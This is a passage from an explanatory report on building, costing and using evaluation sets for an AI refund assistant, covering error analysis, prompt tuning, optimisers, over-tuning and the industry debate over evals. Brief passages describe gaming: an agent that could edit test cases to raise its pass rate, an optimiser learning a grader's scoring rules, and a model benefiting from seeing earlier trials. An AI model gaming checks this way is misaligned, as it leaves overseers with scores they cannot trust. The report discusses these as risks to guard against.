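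At that price, an audit of the shop's 200 cases would cost about $58, whereas the expert would charge $1,000 to reread them at five minutes each. Somebody still has to sort through the results, because the five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to go through the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections. Their method excludes open-ended conversational agents. The shop could try it on cases that code grades from the database, but it has no similar evidence that the method works on cases graded for the tone of a reply.

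The results for writing tests are more mixed. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared human-written and agent-written tests in more than 200,000 files from open-source software projects. Agents covered boundary conditions such as zero and missing values far more often, but their tests were also more likely to give different results from one run to the next, often because they mishandled files or random numbers. These were ordinary software tests rather than cases for an AI product, but an agent writing such cases might well test day 30, day 31 and a $0 order, yet fail to reset the order database between trials.

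Agents are least convincing at deciding what counts as a failure. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". If a model files these complaints under general performance issues, the team may never notice that slow responses are a recurring problem. In Yang's *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps* (2026), Husain and Shankar audited a set of tests for a podcast-writing tool. They found plenty of rules that Yang had fixed in advance, such as the length of each takeaway, but almost no tests based on Yang's corrections to the output. The episode describes AI as bad at producing tests from such corrections.

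Human approval doesn't help much if the person can't see what they are approving. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a trial of Anthropic's evaluation builder, which showed Husain totals for each label and prompted him to say whether he would have scored any case differently. He couldn't answer without reading the conversations.

As in error analysis, it works better if the expert does the reading and the agent does the searching. Husain describes a tool for this that also keeps the list of failure types up to date and chooses which trace to show next. Husain and Shankar also offer instructions that let a coding agent audit a team's whole evaluation process, though they say the audit catches common problems and isn't a complete solution.

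None of these tests followed an agent that maintained a product's set for months, so the shop should limit what it delegates. An agent can draft order records and cases, look for contradictions and suggest which cases to retire. The expert should approve every change to an expected answer, with the conversation and the policy on the same screen. If another agent is rewriting the assistant's prompt, it should not have permission to edit the cases, because it could raise the pass rate by making them easier.

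## How does an evaluation set guide changes to prompts and models?

An evaluation set shows which cases a change fixes and which it breaks before customers use the new version. It doesn't show what to change, so someone has to read traces, guess why the product fails, and use the set to check the guess.

### One prompt change from start to finish

The results in this example are assumptions, like the refund assistant's other figures. In the error analysis, the assistant's most common failure was counting the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. This happened in 7 of 100 random conversations, so it affects about 1,400 conversations a month and costs the shop about $4,200. The engineer decides to fix it first.

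The engineer rereads the seven traces to find the cause. In all seven, the assistant had both dates and the right policy text but used the wrong date. If the order lookup had returned only the order date, no wording in the prompt could have helped. The engineer guesses that the prompt should be explicit and adds one sentence: "The 30 days run from the delivery date." The engineer changes nothing else, because if the model changed too, a better score wouldn't show which change had produced it.

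The set has 12 cases in which the two dates lead to different decisions, and the engineer notes in advance that these should improve. The engineer then runs both versions on all 200 cases, three times each, for $60. Both versions should be run on the same day, because *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) found that an unchanged prompt's score varied by about 0.7 points within a day but drifted by 2.8 points between days.

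| Cases | Old prompt: trials passed | New prompt: trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cases where the date matters | 4 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Other 88 cases in the capability set | 179 of 264 | 181 of 264 |
| 100 cases in the regression set | 297 of 300 | 289 of 300 |
| All 200 cases | 480 of 600 (80%) | 504 of 600 (84%) |

The guess was right, and the overall gain is about twice its standard error, enough to pass the usual test for a real difference. But the assistant did worse on the regression set. The engineer reads the traces whose verdicts changed and finds that all eight new failures come from three cases about parcels that never arrived. These orders have no delivery date, so the assistant now tells customers that their refund window hasn't opened. With the old prompt, it counted from the order date and refunded them.

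The engineer revises the prompt to say that the shop refunds lost parcels in full, and runs the set again for $30. The lost parcels pass, the 12 date cases still pass, and the total is now 85%, so the shop ships the change. If the 12 cases hadn't improved, the engineer should have dropped the new sentence even if the total had gone up, because the guess would have been wrong. The shop can check the results on real customers in the next four-week review. If the failure still affected 7% of conversations, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include it.

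Without an evaluation set, the same change would probably start with a complaint. Anthropic says that teams without evaluation sets wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it and hope nothing else broke. An engineer at the shop might well write the same sentence, try five late returns and see all five pass. Even five inputs drawn at random from the whole set would include a lost parcel only 7% of the time. The shop would then learn about the new mistake from another customer's complaint.

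A new prompt often breaks cases that the old one passed, and the total score can hide this. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and recorded every case that switched between pass and fail. On 49 questions about hearsay law, one rewritten prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the total fell by only one. In nine of 20 rounds of revision, the new prompt broke more of the examples that GPT-5 was learning from than it fixed. Chance explains some of these changes, but probably not most. On 42 instruction-following cases, rerunning an unchanged prompt switched one result, while a rewrite switched ten.

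### Web search in Claude.ai

Some changes reduce one kind of error but increase another, which is why Anthropic's web-search test cases for Claude.ai included questions that didn't need a search. The table uses invented results to illustrate what can happen when an engineer tells a model with web search to search whenever it is unsure.

| | Questions that need a search | Questions that don't | All |
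|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 40 of 50 correct | 45 of 50 correct | 85% |
| "Search whenever unsure" | 49 of 50 correct | 20 of 50 correct | 69% |

A team that tested only cases where the model should search would see its pass rate rise from 80% to 98%. It would ship the change, and its next one would probably make the model search even more.

Anthropic's team had to stop needless searches without weakening the model's ability to do extensive research. The case is a good argument for testing both when a model should search and when it shouldn't. Anthropic hasn't published the pass rates or how many rounds of changes the team needed, so the case doesn't show how much time the evaluation saved.

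### When a score doesn't show what to fix

The engineer could fix the date error because the traces showed which date the assistant had used. Many teams have a score but little idea what caused it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on language models, 17 of whom had this problem. One asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to act on without knowing the cause. A third had asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved documents support the answers, and the best answer was that they would monitor for trends.

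A wrong answer can come from the prompt, the retrieval step, the model or a combination of them. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and relied on what people said about their own work, so 17 out of 19 is not an estimate for the whole industry. Models have improved since the interviews, which took place between February and May 2025, and this will have removed some failures, but better models don't help a team work out whether its retrieval step is broken.

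Grading each component separately is the most direct remedy. *AI Evals* recommends recording the last step that worked and the first that failed, then counting failures to see where they cluster. The table shows the results for the 20 failures in the refund assistant's error analysis, using assumed counts.

| First step that went wrong | Failures | Where to look for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup left out a discount or gift card | 2 | The lookup tool |
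| Policy search missed the paragraph on store credit | 3 | Retrieval |
| Assistant had the facts but made the wrong decision | 9 | Prompt or model |
| Assistant promised a refund but never issued it | 5 | Prompt, model or refund tool |
| Reply left out store credit despite having the policy | 1 | Prompt |

At least five of the 20 failures would remain however the prompt was worded. To check whether a component caused a failure, the engineer can replace its output with a correct one and rerun the case. If the assistant offers store credit once someone pastes in the missing paragraph, retrieval was at fault. Running four cases three times this way costs 60 cents. The evaluation itself may also need fixing. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) includes changing the evaluation among its remedies.

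van der Maden and colleagues add some habits that they saw in more successful teams. For each component, a team should write down its most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust. It should change one thing at a time and log the date, the effect and whether it kept the change. Domain experts should explain why an output fails instead of just marking it wrong. One participant's team reported saving weeks by keeping such records. The study didn't test the advice, but a log of this kind costs almost nothing.

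### Deciding on a new model

A new model is worth trying when error analysis suggests that the current one is causing the failures. A new model won't help with the five failures from the order lookup and the policy search, because it would receive the same incomplete information.

The shop should also adapt the prompt to the new model before comparing the two. Suppose the current prompt includes three warnings against promising refunds too early, because the old model kept doing it. A model that follows instructions more literally might avoid mentioning refunds at all. In an invented comparison, the old model passes 85% of trials. The new one passes only 81% with the old prompt, so a team that stopped there would reject it, but it passes 94% after a day spent adapting the prompt.

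There is some evidence that prompts transfer badly between models. Mitra and Mahmud tuned a maths prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini, then gave it to GPT-4o-mini, which solved 2 of 30 problems with the tuned prompt and 5 with the plain one. The difference is small, but the tuned prompt showed no benefit in this test.

The shop can organise the comparison like this:

1. Run the new model with the current prompt and read its failures.
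2. Retune the prompt for a fixed time, such as a day, so that the work doesn't continue until the new model wins.
3. Run both models, each with its own prompt, on cases that nobody used for tuning.
4. Compare cost and response time as well as pass rates.
5. Read the regression cases that only the new model fails.

Checking individual predictions for regressions matters even when the new model is clearly better overall. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 toxicity-detection study by Ma and colleagues, in which updates to hosted models turned 10.9% of individual predictions from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

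#### Do evaluations turn weeks into days?

Anthropic says that when a better model comes out, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while competitors that have evaluations can upgrade in days. It gives no data for this, and it benefits when customers upgrade quickly because it sells models.

The shop's figures make the claim plausible. With an evaluation set, the engineer might spend a day on the first run and its failures and another day retuning. If the expert then checks 50 replies, working two hours a day, the decision takes about four working days. Without a set, the expert might grade 200 conversations from each of the two versions, which would take 33 hours, or more than three weeks at the same pace. Each revised prompt would add about eight working days.

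However, a team without evaluations can also switch models in an afternoon after trying a few inputs, though it would be less certain of the result. The team with a set has already spent 107 hours building it, and the set may not suit the new model. Qodo found this when its coding tests didn't show the gains from Claude Opus 4.5. "Days instead of weeks" fairly describes two careful teams, but nobody has shown that it describes the typical difference between companies.

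### Automatic prompt optimisers

An automatic prompt optimiser runs much of this loop. It proposes a prompt, scores it on the cases, keeps the better versions and repeats. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method in which a language model reads failed attempts, describes what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The method chooses which prompts to rewrite further based on their scores on individual cases, so it can keep a prompt that solves an unusual case even if its average score is mediocre. Across six tasks, it beat a reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer runs. It also beat MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser, by over 10%.

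In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) also measured large gains from GEPA, which raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 51.1 to 62.5 on six benchmarks. But on GPT-4.1-mini, a much simpler method matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer runs. This method shows a model some random examples, asks it for a prompt and keeps whichever prompt scores best. The tie rests on a single run of the experiment, and GEPA did better on some reasoning tasks, leading by 6 points on questions that require several searches. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from trying many prompts and measuring them, which an engineer with an evaluation set can do without special software.

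Prompt optimisation may help stronger models less. Yang and Li tried four kinds of optimiser on Qwen3.8-Flash, a reasoning model, and found no significant improvement, though many of their comparisons used only 20 test examples. They argue that a better prompt can correct misunderstood instructions and formats, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks or complete an answer that a length limit cuts off. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, every method scored at the bottom of the scale. The optimiser in Cisco Foundation AI's *Fully Automated Prompt Optimization* tries to address this by changing the prompt first, then changing the product's structure when it traces failures to something other than the prompt.

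Prompt optimisers are cheap to use only when grading is cheap. In Chen's tests, optimising a prompt and then testing it cost between $7.70 and $11.34 on average, compared with $0.43 for testing the original. The simple method used an average of 1,761 runs. At the shop's 5 cents a trial, those runs would cost about $88 with code checks, but having the expert grade every output would add about $8,800.

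Husain and Shankar's more basic objection, in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?* (2025), is that an optimiser can improve a prompt on known failures but "cannot discover new ones", which takes error analysis. Writing a prompt by hand also forces people to work out what they want. They accept that optimisers can help with final improvements once a team has good evaluations.

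The measured gains don't contradict them, because benchmarks come with prepared cases and graders. If the shop's set had contained no lost parcels, an optimiser could have adopted the faulty date rule and reported a higher score. The shop should therefore wait to use an optimiser until error analysis stops finding new kinds of failure, and then start with decisions that code can grade.

### Over-tuning and the held-out set

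Each time an engineer or an optimiser keeps a prompt because it scored better on the evaluation set, the prompt fits the cases in that set a little more closely. After many rounds, it may do well on them and badly on new requests. This is called over-tuning or overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody copies a case into the prompt.

To avoid overfitting to the evaluation set, the team keeps some cases out of day-to-day work and runs this held-out set only to check a version it is ready to ship. Mitra and Mahmud's results show how far scores on held-out cases can differ from scores on the cases used every day.

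| Task and model | Gain on tuning cases, points | Gain on held-out cases, points |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Competition maths, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 |
| Average of all 17 rewritten prompts | +7.9 | +5.2 |

Each row is based on fewer than 50 cases, so the average is more informative. About two-thirds of the gain carried over to new cases. In a separate experiment, the optimiser was deliberately allowed to learn from the test cases, and accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the test cases stayed hidden.

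Small tuning sets seem especially risky. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each passed 16 of 24 development cases but were 8.3 points apart on 120 held-out ones. By contrast, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found no noticeable gap between 150 clinical notes used for tuning and 150 held-out notes. Small sets can still help, though. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected a prompt on only 24 tasks, and its score on 500 tasks with entirely different topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks.

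A prompt that keeps getting longer is a warning sign of over-tuning. *TextReg* (2026) links over-tuning to prompts that accumulate narrow instructions, and warns that such prompts can pass held-out cases of the same kind but fail when requests change. In the shop's prompt, an instruction such as "if a customer mentions a cracked lamp, ask for photos" suggests that the engineer is tuning the prompt to one case rather than to a kind of problem.

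The shop could hold out 50 of its 200 cases from tuning. Variants of one situation should stay on the same side of the split, or the engineer will in effect tune on the held-out cases too. With three trials per case, 50 cases can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. That is enough to expose a collapse like the one in *MAGE*, but not the ordinary loss of a third of a gain. The held-out cases lose their value if the engineer consults them after every edit. The 100 fresh conversations that the expert already grades every four weeks can serve as another check, because no one has tuned the current prompt on them.

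### False improvements

An optimiser can also raise the score by learning how the grader works. In one of Yang and Li's tests, GEPA reportedly raised GPT-6's score on a financial task by 14 points, although the two scores in the paper are almost 19 points apart. They attribute about 3.5 of the 14 points to the optimiser reconstructing the scoring rules, including a fixed format for summaries, from the feedback it received, and the rest to better instructions. The shop could get a similar result if its judge checked for the words "store credit" and the new prompt put them in every reply.

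A faulty test setup can raise scores without any tuning. Claude scored higher in some of Anthropic's internal evaluations because it could see the history of earlier trials. The shop's engineer could easily miss the same defect. Suppose the old version runs first and issues 60 refunds, and the order database doesn't reset. The new version can then pass by promising those refunds without issuing them, because the code check finds them already in the database. The engineer would conclude that the new prompt had stopped the assistant from making empty promises, and would ship a version that still makes them.

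Running the old version twice is a good way to catch this. If the second run scores clearly higher, the setup is at fault. The extra run costs $30. The engineer should also log which model answered each request. Yang and Li found that commercial gateways, services that pass requests on to models, had silently sent some of their requests to other models during outages. They now check the model's name in every response and exclude results they can't verify.

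## Does the investment pay back?

On the assumed figures, the refund assistant's evaluation set pays for itself in its first year if it keeps the pass rate about 3.7 points higher than it would otherwise be. A shop with a tenth of the traffic could never recover the same cost. The gain is hard to measure because a shop with an evaluation set can't see how it would have done without one. Many people who promise large returns sell evaluation tools or models.

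### The break-even point

Each one-point gain in pass rate prevents 200 wrong answers a month. At $3 per wrong answer, that saves $600 a month, or $7,200 a year. Building the set costs $8,000 and a year's upkeep costs $18,950, so the shop needs a gain of about 3.7 points, held for all twelve months, to recover the first year's $26,950. From the second year on, a gain of about 2.6 points is enough because the shop only has to recover the upkeep.

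Holding the gain all year is difficult. If the improvement arrives at the start of the fourth month, it has to be 5 points. If it grows steadily from zero, it has to reach 7.5 points by the end of the year.

The benefit of an evaluation set depends on traffic and on the cost of a mistake, but the cost of the set hardly changes with traffic because the expert reads the same number of conversations however many customers there are. The table shows how many points of improvement would cover the first year's cost.

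| Conversations a month | $1 per wrong answer | $3 per wrong answer | $30 per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 112 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 20,000 | 11 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

An assistant with an 80% pass rate can improve by at most 20 points. With 2,000 conversations a month and $3 per mistake, even a perfect assistant would save just $14,400 a year. Hiring an expert at $500 an hour also makes the investment harder to recover. The first year would then cost about $138,000, and the original shop would need to gain 19 of its 20 available points to break even. But mistakes usually cost more in products that need such experts, which is why the last column matters.

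The small shop still has a cheaper option. Suppose its expert reads 100 conversations for $500 and writes 20 cases for $300, and an engineer spends ten hours on simple code checks for $1,000. That costs $1,800 in total, which a gain of 2.5 points would recover in a year.

Reading conversations alone may bring much of the benefit. In the larger shop, counting the 30 days from the wrong date costs $50,400 a year, so fixing that failure would cover the first-year budget almost twice over. But the expert found the failure by reading 100 conversations, and the engineer fixed it with one sentence, so that saving comes from the reading rather than the 200 cases. The cases brought a smaller benefit by revealing that the new sentence stopped refunds for lost parcels. If lost parcels made up 1% of conversations, that mistake would have cost $600 a month until someone noticed it.

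### What a test adds to a decision

In economics, the value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the information than without it. A test that can't change the decision therefore has no value.

Suppose a new prompt has a 60% chance of raising the pass rate by 2 points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 3. If the shop ships it untested, the average gain is zero (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3). If the shop knew beforehand whether each prompt would help, it would ship only the good ones and gain 1.2 points on average (0.6 × 2).

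A paired test on 200 cases gets most of the way there. With one trial per case, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. For these odds, the best rule is to ship unless the new prompt scores more than half a point worse, a cutoff halfway between the two possible effects. Either effect is then 2.5 points from the cutoff, so the test judges about 87% of changes correctly:

average gain = 0.6 × 0.87 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.13 × 3 = 0.9 points

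That is worth about $540 a month for as long as the effect lasts, and running both versions costs $20. Running three trials per case costs another $40 and raises the accuracy to about 95% and the average gain to 1.1 points.

A shop that waited for statistical significance would lose most of this gain, with the average falling to 0.17 points. It would ship a prompt only after measuring a gain of at least 4.4 points, and only 14% of the good prompts would reach that. Significance tests are designed to stop researchers from announcing effects that don't exist, but an engineer choosing between two prompts that the shop can replace next week mostly needs to pick the one more likely to be better.

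At $540 a month each, eight or nine such decisions spread over the year would repay the first-year cost. This assumes that the effects last and add up, which gets less likely as the easy improvements run out. The odds are also invented, but a team that logs its changes could replace them with its own record of how often changes helped.

Testing is worth much less when a change is almost certainly good. If the chance of a 2-point gain were 95%, shipping without a test would gain 1.75 points on average. Testing first and applying the same cutoff would gain only 1.63, because the engineer would reject 13% of the good prompts. In that case, the engineer should hold the change back only if the test shows a large drop.

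#### Faster model upgrades

An evaluation set can also help a team improve its product sooner. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Descript engineers Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) report that their system measures quality, cost and speed for each model change in under six hours. They presented this at a conference run by Anthropic, whose models they were discussing, but Descript sells video editing, not evaluation.

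In the invented model comparison for the refund assistant, the new model was 9 points better, which is worth $5,400 a month. With the evaluation set, the team can decide about 13 working days sooner, which is worth roughly $3,200, and the expert grades 350 fewer conversations, which saves $1,750. Two such upgrades in a year would cover more than a third of the first-year cost, but few upgrades will bring a 9-point improvement.

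### Rare and expensive failures

The break-even calculation treats every wrong answer as a $3 loss, which is misleading if a few cost far more. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address once in every 2,000 conversations, and each incident costs the shop $500 in staff time and compensation. Ten incidents a month cost $5,000 but lower the pass rate by only 0.05 points. A prompt that added 2 points and introduced this fault would look like a clear success while losing the shop $3,800 a month.

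A random sample of 200 conversations has less than a 10% chance of showing the fault even once. The team has to think of the fault and write cases that provoke it, such as one in which a customer types somebody else's order number. If such a case fails, it should block the release, whatever the average score.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If the assistant passes 6,000 independent trials without a failure, the team can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. With code checks at 5 cents a trial, this costs $300. Running the same 20 cases 300 times would also produce 6,000 trials, but it would test only those 20 situations.

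If the set prevented this one fault, it would repay its first-year cost in under six months. This is the best argument for a set at a company with little traffic, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any budget by imagining an expensive enough failure. The shop's past complaints and refunds are a better guide to what rare failures cost.

### OpenAI's receipt example

OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a guide for developers, works through a similar calculation for an invented company that processes a million expense receipts a year. About 5% of the receipts need an audit. An audit costs $2, and failing to audit a receipt that needed it costs $30 on average. The guide provides a formula for the yearly cost, which gives these results:

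| System | Needed audits missed | Other receipts wrongly audited | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 3% | 2% | $380,000 |
| First AI version | 1 of 8 | 1 of 12 | $443,000 |
| New prompt and cheaper model | 0 of 8 | 1 of 12 | $261,000 |

The first AI version cuts processing costs from $200,000 to $10,000 but still loses the company $63,000 a year because its mistakes are expensive. A company that looked only at processing costs would have launched it, so the avoided loss is a fair measure of the evaluation's value in this example. The $119,000 saved by the last version is the value of the AI system itself, excluding development and maintenance costs, which the formula omits.

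The example also shows why a team should estimate how much money a low score costs before trying to improve it. The system got merchant names wrong 85% of the time, its worst result, but these errors were mostly differences such as "Shell Gasoline" for "Shell Oil #2144" and had no effect on the audit decisions. Missed handwritten marks were a much better target. The guide estimates that if such marks appeared on 1% of receipts, missing half of them would cost $75,000 a year.

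Some of the guide's figures are inconsistent. It first reports two missed audits and two unnecessary ones, then one of each. It also puts the cost of unnecessary audits at $475,000, which by its own formula matches three errors in 12 receipts. Two errors would cost about $317,000.

The larger problem is that the set has 20 receipts, only eight of which needed an audit. The last version's saving disappears if it misses 8.5% of needed audits, and a system that missed that many would still catch all eight about half the time. This is why OpenAI says it doesn't quite believe the saving yet. A better check would be to audit 680 random receipts, which would cost only $1,360 at the guide's price and include about 34 that needed an audit. If the system caught all 34, the company could be 95% confident that it was saving money on missed audits and processing, provided the rate of unnecessary audits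 didn't rise.

That second rate is even less certain. With one error in 12, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 35%, or between $28,000 and about $670,000 a year. The example is a good template for linking scores to money, but it isn't evidence of what a real company earned.

### Do better scores mean better results for users?

The break-even calculation assumes that gains on the evaluation set carry over fully to customers, but often they don't. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments with rewritten prompts, about two-thirds of the average gain on the tuning cases carried over to new ones. At that rate, the shop would need a gain of 5.6 points on its own set to produce the 3.7-point gain for customers that it needs to break even.

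Customers may not respond to a real gain either. GitHub's comparison of offline benchmarks with A/B results found no statistically significant link. The shop can claim $3 per avoided mistake only if avoiding mistakes leads to fewer complaints, repeat contacts or lost sales. It could test this by tracking those outcomes for the 100 conversations the expert grades every four weeks. If customers who got wrong answers are no more likely than others to complain, make contact again or stop buying, the $3 is too high.

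A company can have accurate scores and still misjudge what users want. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent, Claude Code, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Anthropic says its internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and about five weeks later the company reversed the change. The evaluations had detected the loss, but pass rates don't measure how much longer users would wait to avoid it. An A/B test could have helped, but it might also have misled, because most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, and a team could easily have read that as approval.

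The complaints also brought Anthropic bad publicity. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared in Fortune nine days before the company published its explanation, and Anthropic then reset usage limits for all subscribers. The shop would have to count effects like these separately, because the $3 per wrong answer doesn't include damage to its reputation.

### What teams do in practice

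Many teams with working products have no evaluation set. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in production or in pilot use between April and November 2025. Fifteen had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Only one of the other five had built its set from scratch with expert labels. The other four had assembled theirs from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

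In the survey that accompanied the interviews, 31 respondents described how they evaluated their deployed agents. People checked outputs in 74% of these systems, a model judge in 52%, and fixed rules in 42%. The 74% includes systems where experts approve an agent's suggestions before they take effect, which is as much a part of running the product as of evaluating it. This kind of review makes sense when a person would read the output anyway, such as an engineer deciding whether to act on an agent's diagnosis of a fault. At the refund assistant's volume, it would cost $100,000 a month.

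These results show that a company can launch an agent without a formal set, but not that it is better off without one, since the study left out products that had failed or never launched. In seven of the 20 cases, gaps in evaluation forced the team to rely on expert review while it built its own test sets. Other teams had good reasons not to build one. One customised its product so heavily for each client that no shared set would fit, and some in regulated fields needed months to collect and label the data. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

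In the AlphaEval survey, 63% of companies had low confidence in their updates and 26% had high confidence. These figures don't show that evaluation gives teams confidence, because Lu and colleagues combined the two in their answer options. "High confidence" included having an established evaluation system, and "low confidence" included lacking a reliable one. A company that was confident without a system, or doubtful despite having one, had no accurate option to choose.

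The survey can't show that evaluation causes confidence, and confidence wouldn't prove that the updates worked. The companies all came from a single startup accelerator, and 27 of the 50 invited replied. More usefully, the survey found that few companies had well-developed evaluation practices. Only three had structured test sets with automated grading, six fed A/B results back into development, and nine checked a handful of good examples by hand.

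### Claude Code and the case for doing less

Claude Code is the best-known product that succeeded before it had much formal evaluation. Its lead engineer, Boris Cherny, says in the Latent Space interview *Claude Code* that it began as personal experiments with a model in a terminal. Colleagues started using it every day, then the company's engineers and researchers did, and the team decided to release it because the number of daily users was rising.

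The team made at least one important design decision mostly by feel. Early versions found relevant code through a prepared index. The team compared this with letting the model search the files itself, which worked much better. When asked which benchmark showed this, Cherny said it was "mostly vibes", with some internal benchmarks. Anthropic added formal evaluations only later, and these eventually covered harder problems such as over-engineering.

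This approach worked because of conditions that many products lack. The developers were also expert users, so they could recognise a bad result immediately. They met failures many times a day, and so did the researchers who trained the models. They were also looking for large differences, which can be detected with fewer than 200 cases. A company building an internal tool for its own engineers could reasonably copy this approach and perhaps never need more than a few regression tests.

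This approach suits the refund assistant much less well. Its developers don't use it as customers every day, so they are less likely to notice problems themselves. Customer ratings won't help much either. With about 400 ratings a month, a 3-point fall in quality is no larger than the ordinary difference between two months.

An A/B test is more realistic. To reliably detect a 3-point difference, the shop would need about 5,600 conversations, or eight days of traffic, if it could tell from customers' behaviour whether each answer was right. The small shop, with 2,000 conversations a month, would need almost three months for the same test. It can't afford the full evaluation set and can't rely on A/B tests either, so its best option is to read conversations.

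Internal use stopped being enough even at Anthropic. In spring 2026, a bug deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and daily use by staff all missed it, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Two unrelated experiments had kept its engineers from seeing the problem, and the company has since promised that more staff will use the exact version customers get. An ordinary evaluation set would probably have missed the bug too, because a test that starts a new session and finishes in ten minutes doesn't include an hour of idle time.

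User feedback was also slow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says complaints about Claude began in early August 2025 but were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation. The company began investigating only in late August, and found three infrastructure faults. Since Anthropic took weeks to recognise the decline even with so many users, a small company can't expect customer feedback to reveal one within days.

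### The 2025 dispute over evals

In 2025, people who build AI products argued publicly about whether formal evaluations were worth having. Li and Goyal (2025), in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, wrote that products can now adapt to each user, so it makes little sense to keep optimising the average experience, and concluded that "the future is evals." Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells evaluation tools.

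Raindrop, which sells monitoring and A/B testing, replied that the opposite was true and that its customers pay for its product alongside Braintrust's because they can't learn what they need to know from evals. Raindrop has a point about personalised products, where a fixed set covers a smaller share of what happens as users' experiences diverge. But it also uses an evaluation system internally, so the two companies disagree more about emphasis than about whether to test.

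A widely shared tweet went further and said that Claude Code used no evals. Aakash, a podcast host, told Goyal about a product manager who was promoting evals at work when their boss heard the claim. Goyal disputed the tweet and argued that engineers who build coding tools have good intuition about what other engineers want. He also said that informal "vibe checks" are evals, but this point relies on changing the definition. If trying a few messages counts as an evaluation, every team already has one and must still decide whether to spend $26,950 on something more systematic.

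In hacktrace's *evals are a scam and we're being gaslit*, the founder of a startup that raised money to sell evals argues that most AI products don't need them. Part of the argument is that companies have copied model developers, who need to measure general ability, when a product only has to do its own job. That is a sound objection to running public benchmarks on a refund assistant, but a weaker one to testing it on 200 cases about the shop's own refunds.

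LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* takes a middle position, accepting that skipping evals and relying on users can be the right choice for some tasks. O'Reilly's *evals are not all you need* adds that nobody can predict everything users will type into an AI product, which is another reason to read live conversations.

Nearly everyone in the argument had something to sell.

| Who | Position | What they sell |
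|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evals speed up development, and their value compounds | Models |
| OpenAI | Evals should be the core of development | Models and an evaluation product |
| Husain and Shankar | Error analysis deserves a large share of development time | A paid course on evals |
| Li and Goyal | Evals will replace much A/B testing | Evaluation tools |
| Raindrop | Evals aren't enough | Monitoring and A/B testing |
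| hacktrace | Most products don't need evals | Evaluation tools |
| LangWatch | Use evals alongside other methods | Evaluation tools |

People who sell these tools see more products than most, and their commercial interest doesn't make their claims false, but none of them published what a customer spent and earned. Axios (2026) reported that Braintrust raised $80 million at a valuation of $800 million, which shows that investors expect companies to buy evaluation tools but not whether the buyers get their money back.

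By 2026, the two sides had moved closer. Raindrop's Ben Hylak, whose company had said evals weren't enough, now recommends testing the whole system and tracking problems in production (Hylak (2026), in *Designing Agents*). pmdata's *The Return of the Eval* says that evals have come back after a year in which the most vocal commentators called them dead, though it bases this on a packed event held by Arize, another company that sells evaluation tools. Some teams had added evals regardless of the debate. lethain's *Building an internal agent* describes adding them to the automatic checks on every code change because the existing tests never ran a whole workflow from start to finish. That agent was for internal use, where the case for skipping evals is supposed to be strongest.
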